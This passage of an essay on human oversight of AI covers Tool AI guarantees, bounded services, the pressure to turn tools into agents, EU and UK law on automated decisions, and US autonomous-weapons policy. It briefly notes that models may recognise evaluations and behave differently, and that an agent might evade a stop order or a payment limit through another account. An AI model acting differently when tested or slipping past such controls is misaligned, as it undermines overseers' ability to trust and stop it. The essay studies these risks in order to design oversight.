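But people can also set firm limits and let the outputs vary within them, instead of fixing every output or keeping only a stop button.

### Tool AI with stated probabilities

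Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limits of this kind for what he calls Tool AI. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, which he wants developers to avoid. AlphaGo, for example, lacks generality because it plays the board game Go better than any person but does nothing else. Being a tool doesn't make a system safe. Aguirre notes that a chainsaw and a pet tiger can both kill you, though he considers only the tiger inherently unsafe.

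In his account, meaningful control has two parts. People stay centrally involved and don't delegate important decisions, and where a system does act on its own, a guarantee limits what it can do. By a guarantee he means the probability that something happens, plus a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other fields already publish figures such as the average time between failures.

The bank might have a guarantee that its agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance per task of sending more than $10,000 without approval. The agent could still decide whom to contact and what to write, so the bank would keep the benefit of using AI. Tool AI therefore avoids the dilemma in principle.

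Establishing the failure rate is the hard part. If the bank relies on testing alone, it needs about three million consecutive tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. At 12,000 tasks a day, that takes 250 days, and a significant update to the model would restart the count. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the agent has to behave the same way in both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

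Adding safeguards to a system can produce failure estimates that are too low. One of Manheim's readers described how engineers give a truck two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies, then multiply the chances of failure. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in 1,000 tasks, they fail together once in a million. But if both rely on the same AI model, the second might fail in half the cases where the first does. They would then fail together once in 2,000 tasks, or 500 times as often.

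Current practice relies more on reasons than on numbers. The main claims in Anthropic's report use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Such wording is more honest than a precise figure nobody can defend, but it isn't yet what Aguirre asks for.

Aguirre's best hope for a number close to zero is mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In March 2025 he wrote that such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to extend them. AI has become much better at formal proof since then. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

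A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. Mathematicians already had one for that theorem, and the bank has one for a payment limit, so it could prove that its payment program enforces the limit. It can't do the same for "treats customers fairly" because it has no exact statement of what that means. A proof about the payment program also assumes that the agent has no other way to move money, such as emailing an employee who can transfer it.

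### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. Together they could do anything people might want from a single general agent, including developing new services. In one of his examples, a translation system could know a great deal about the world and outperform every human translator while still only translating.

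Such a system isn't ordinary software, because nobody wrote rules for each sentence and perhaps nobody understands how it works inside. Drexler argues that people can control an opaque system anyway, by restricting the information and resources it receives. Bounded services are therefore a plausible way out of the dilemma, at least for jobs that divide into clear tasks.

The difficulty comes when people connect the services. Suppose one service at the bank estimates risk, another writes letters and a third makes payments. If the bank adds a fourth that decides when to use the others, it may have built an agent out of bounded parts. Drexler grants that using services reduces the problem of controlling general agents but doesn't solve it, and that developers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

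Drexler also distinguishes three human roles: participating in the work, guiding it and monitoring it. He argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its main loop, so their oversight needn't slow it down. This resembles the usual argument for supervision, but he wants more care with applications that act on the world, such as a bank's payment agent, than with basic research.

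### Do tools turn into agents?

Both proposals assume that an AI system built as a tool will remain one. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could avoid much of the danger from advanced AI by building tools rather than agents. His example was Google Maps, which shows users a route but leaves the driving to them, so they can ignore the route if they choose.

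The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay that economic pressure favours turning tool AIs into agents. An agent that acts immediately is worth more than a tool that waits for a person, so competition favours removing the person. That pressure would apply to people who supervise a system as well as to those who approve its decisions. Branwen also argued that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and calculations can learn more from them.

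Coding assistants have developed roughly as Branwen predicted. They began by suggesting lines for programmers to accept, and many now run commands by themselves, with experienced users manually approving fewer and fewer of them. In the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), Yampolskiy describes AI's development as a switch "from tools to agents". He notes that a hammer makes no decisions about whether to build a house or kill someone.

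Aguirre partly concedes the point. He says in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. A model that writes good plans for a person to follow needs only a fairly simple program around it to carry them out.

The pressure towards agents doesn't refute Karnofsky's idea, because companies face other pressures too. Aguirre wants caps on computing power and strict legal liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, with lighter treatment for developers who can show that a system is limited. If a bank had to pay for every mistake an autonomous agent made, a tool that waits for an officer might be cheaper. But the pressure towards agents would remain, so people who want a tool have to keep it one by refusing it new permissions as it improves.

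### Where the EU draws the line

The EU had to decide what separates AI from other software, because its AI Act applies only to AI systems and certain AI models. The Act's definition requires a system to have some autonomy. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that this excludes systems designed to run "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention".

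The EU doesn't count a system under full manual control as AI, but this gives the original objection little support because the guidelines define such control very narrowly. If a person enters the data and the system produces a result that nobody exactly specified, it has enough autonomy to count. *What is an AI system*, a reading of the guidelines by the law firm Hogan Lovells, confirms that autonomy in this sense includes systems with a human in the loop. So a bank can't take its lending software outside the definition by having officers make the final decision on every loan, because the software still generates the recommendations.

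The system must also infer how to generate its outputs, for example by learning from data or by reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. The definition excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote. It doesn't require a system to keep learning after release, so a model whose weights never change can still count as AI.

The guidelines' examples fit the idea of control only loosely. A chess program that searches possible moves by fixed rules is excluded, even though it can surprise and beat its programmer. The guidelines include early medical expert systems, although doctors could read the knowledge in them.

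It is hard to say whether the bank's short formula counts as AI. The guidelines mention logistic regression among established methods outside the definition, but in a passage about mathematical optimisation, not scoring people. A neural network trained on old loans would much more clearly count as AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the definition means.

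The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether people can stop it, so even a perfect stop button wouldn't turn an AI system into ordinary software under EU law.

### What supervisors would have left to do

If the bank had specified and verified everything its software does, supervisors could spend little time looking for surprising outputs. They would check the inputs for faults like the salary error and consider whether the rules still suit current conditions. For example, they would have to notice if a recession made old loans a poor guide to new ones.

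If the bank has only a stop button, it relies mostly on its supervisors, and the earlier points about slow alarms and fading skills apply in full. If a stop order takes five minutes to reach the right person, an agent making 500 decisions an hour will make about 42 more in that time. The bank should hold regular drills for stopping the agent and check that it can't continue through another account or program. It should also keep enough loan officers to take over, or managers will hesitate to press the button.

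If the bank has proved that its agent can't pay out more than $10,000 a day, supervisors can concentrate on the mistakes that limit still allows. The agent could send $100 to each of 100 wrong people, or write to a customer about somebody else's debt. Supervisors also need to check the assumptions behind the proof whenever anyone changes the agent's permissions. If an employee gave the agent access to a second payment account, the proof might no longer apply, even though the verified program hadn't changed.

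## What law and military policy require of the person

Laws set out what a person must be able to do, or which decisions a machine may not make alone. They rarely prescribe approval or supervision by name, so the choice between them depends on these requirements. The EU's two main rules differ on this point, and US military policy allows every arrangement.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so the invented bank's lending software would qualify if the bank operated in the EU. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

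- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

Nothing on this list requires the system to wait for a person's approval. A bank whose software pays out each loan after an hour could satisfy Article 14 without anyone approving loans, as long as a trained officer can spot problems and cancel loans within that hour. Baum and Laux therefore read the article as requiring supervision by someone prepared for the job, not just anyone with a stop button. An officer who approves loans may also oversee the software, but clicking "approve" on every file isn't enough.

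Article 14 also leaves room for people who approve each decision. Its passage on automation bias specifically mentions systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, as when a loan officer signs each file. The article therefore seems to set a minimum for both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. A bank may require a person to approve each decision, but someone must still be able to notice that the software is failing and stop it.

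The EU AI Act requires human approval for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But if lawmakers consider the two-person requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where such systems are most useful.

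Article 26 also requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Poland's employment offices would have struggled to meet this standard, because some managers forbade advisers from changing the algorithm's categories.

These high-risk rules don't bind the bank yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. The rules for uses such as lending now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026. The delay came partly because Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock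 and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

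Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. If an officer takes part in each decision, the decisions are not solely automated, and Article 22 doesn't apply.

But the article permits full automation if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant put their case to a human and contest the result, but a refusal stands unless that human changes it.

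Baum and Laux think the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR protects people poorly. On its face, the test is whether a person was present, whereas the test in Article 14 of the AI Act is whether the person can be effective. Good supervision under the AI Act may therefore protect applicants better than the approval the GDPR seems to require. European data protection authorities have narrowed this gap. Their guidelines don't count a token gesture as human involvement and require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

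### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay what they owe, and supplies them to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to an applicant whom the court papers call OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete the entries OQ considered wrong.

SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

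In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract (case C-634/21). The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

The judges wanted to close a gap that could have left OQ without an explanation. If the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe OQ an explanation, because it hadn't decided anything. The lender would owe one but couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

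A decision still falls under Article 22 if an officer merely follows a score. The officer is still a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, but in law the decision may already have happened when the computer produced the score. Baum and Laux accept that their causal definitions help frame this legal question but don't settle it.

The court didn't set a threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and a high rate of agreement with the score can't alone establish whether a lender does so. The court also didn't ban credit scoring, and it left the German court to examine whether national law provided a valid exception. The case concerned a score from an outside agency. When a bank runs its own software, the same organisation produces the score and makes the loan, so a court would probably go straight to whether the loan officer's part in the decision was meaningful.

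### Britain changes the default

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

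In a larger change, a British bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, although strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The bank must instead tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. Previously, the default was to involve a person before the decision.

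This saves a lot of work because officers read only the contested files. But it relies on applicants to notice errors, and a polite refusal can hide them.

The table applies the three sets of rules to the invented bank. The entries are one reading of the law, and no court has ruled on them.

| What happens at the bank | GDPR Article 22 | UK rules | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer weighs each file and can depart from the score | Not solely automated | Not solely automated | Can comply if somebody can also monitor and stop the software |
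| An officer signs whatever the score suggests | Probably solely automated | Probably solely automated | Probably fails |
| The software decides, and an officer can cancel within an hour | Solely automated for loans that nobody examines, so the bank needs an exception | Allowed with safeguards | Can comply if the officer has the skill, time and authority to step in |
| The software decides and nobody can intervene | Needs an exception | Allowed with safeguards | Fails |

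As the third row shows, supervision fits the AI Act most naturally but still needs an exception under the GDPR, because a supervisor who never opened a case file took no part in that decision.

### Human judgment over the use of force

The AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military use. The best-known military rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012. As of March 2026, the latest version was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

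The directive doesn't require a human to approve each shot, though many people read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It then sets conditions for developing and using such weapons, which none of them could meet if every shot needed approval.

A commander can exercise this judgment earlier, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

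Many of the directive's other safeguards are limits set in advance. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or escalate by getting further input from an operator. The department must test weapons against opponents who adapt, and test them again if machine learning changes how the weapons operate.

Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for an urgent military need. These officials approve the weapons, but not the individual targets the weapons later attack.

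In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the directive every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was due by September 3. The safeguards described above come from the January 2023 version, so readers who need the current rule should check for a later one.

The memorandum's aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. A revision could weaken oversight considerably without changing the famous phrase, because the phrase depends so heavily on the tests and reviews around it.

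The definitions are also in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them, and CSIS wants the software that links the steps of an attack to count as a weapon system itself. The dispute matters for the staff who approved up to 80 targets an hour, because under the 2023 definitions a weapon that only attacks targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, however little time the operator had to select them.

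Congress may spell out what human judgment involves. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. Autonomous weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene or terminate an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how the weapons selected targets. Nearly all of these are requirements for human supervision. The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons, banning the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one.

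The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments at the UN disagree about whether to write a new treaty and whether its central word should be "control" or "judgment". In March 2026 the US delegation opposed "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Control implies that someone can still affect the weapon, whereas a commander could exercise judgment before launch and have no influence afterwards.

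The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a prominent supporter of new law. Its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration and area, along with supervision and a way to intervene in time, but it doesn't ask that a person approve every shot. An air defence gun that fires at incoming rockets while a soldier watches could probably remain in use under these rules.

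The US and Russia lead the opposition to new binding rules. Both have tried to keep any text close to existing law, which already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants.

The two camps met in Geneva in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus. Løvold, who favours a treaty on AI weapons, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states had supported a one-year deadline. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, on the last night of the conference, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

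Russia still refused. By 3:30, the draft mandate used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions. The members adopted a mandate to elaborate an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks will continue until 2028, and blames Russia for the failure to agree on a text. Jurist and Løvold blame the US as well. The accounts are compatible because, according to Løvold, both countries weakened the text in earlier rounds and Russia rejected the final wording.

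Any single member can still block a binding result, so Løvold thinks states that want one must negotiate it elsewhere. Governments did this for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the US, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

### Who takes the blame

If AI is a tool, responsibility for its mistakes belongs to the people and organisations that make and use it. When the bank's software refuses good applicants, the person responsible may be the engineer who chose the data, the director who bought the software or the manager who set the pace of work, though the officer on duty is the easiest to find.

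The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the panel was misleading.

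Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they rarely flew by hand at cruising altitude. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had left them badly prepared for the situation.

The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly, because the operator's inattention contributed to it. Uber's decisions also contributed, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

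Every error that approvers let through has their name on it. Under the original assumptions, the invented bank's 75 approvers miss 48 errors a day, or about 14 each in a month of 22 working days. The six supervisors examine and pass about 17 errors a day, or about 62 each per month. A supervisor could therefore have far more errors to answer for than an approver, because there are so few supervisors.

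Supervisors also seem more likely than approvers to be blamed for what they couldn't prevent. Because they have formal power to stop the system, people can easily ask after an accident why they didn't, even if the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the crash. An approver can at least leave a suspicious file unsigned, but loses that advantage when managers demand 80 approvals an hour. The risk of such blame therefore depends less on whether someone is called a supervisor or an approver than on how far their formal power exceeds the time, information and authority they have to use it.

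The law can shift blame away from the human overseer by giving duties to those who build and deploy the system. Under the AI Act, the provider must build in or specify workable oversight measures, and the deployer must choose capable overseers and support them. If a bank gives an officer 45 seconds per file and punishes refusals, the bank may have broken the law even if the officer signed off on every decision. For a large company, fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

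New EU product liability rules also treat software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and let people claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not the cost of a wrongly refused loan.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself, and a company must answer for the car's behaviour. The person becomes responsible again after the car has signalled them to take over and they have had enough time to do so. The Act matches blame to control much more closely than the outcome in Tempe did.

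Such duties don't stop an employer from dismissing the officer, and they help in court only if someone can show what the work was like. A bank that records its officers' every click but not the length of their queue will have much more evidence about the officers than about their managers.
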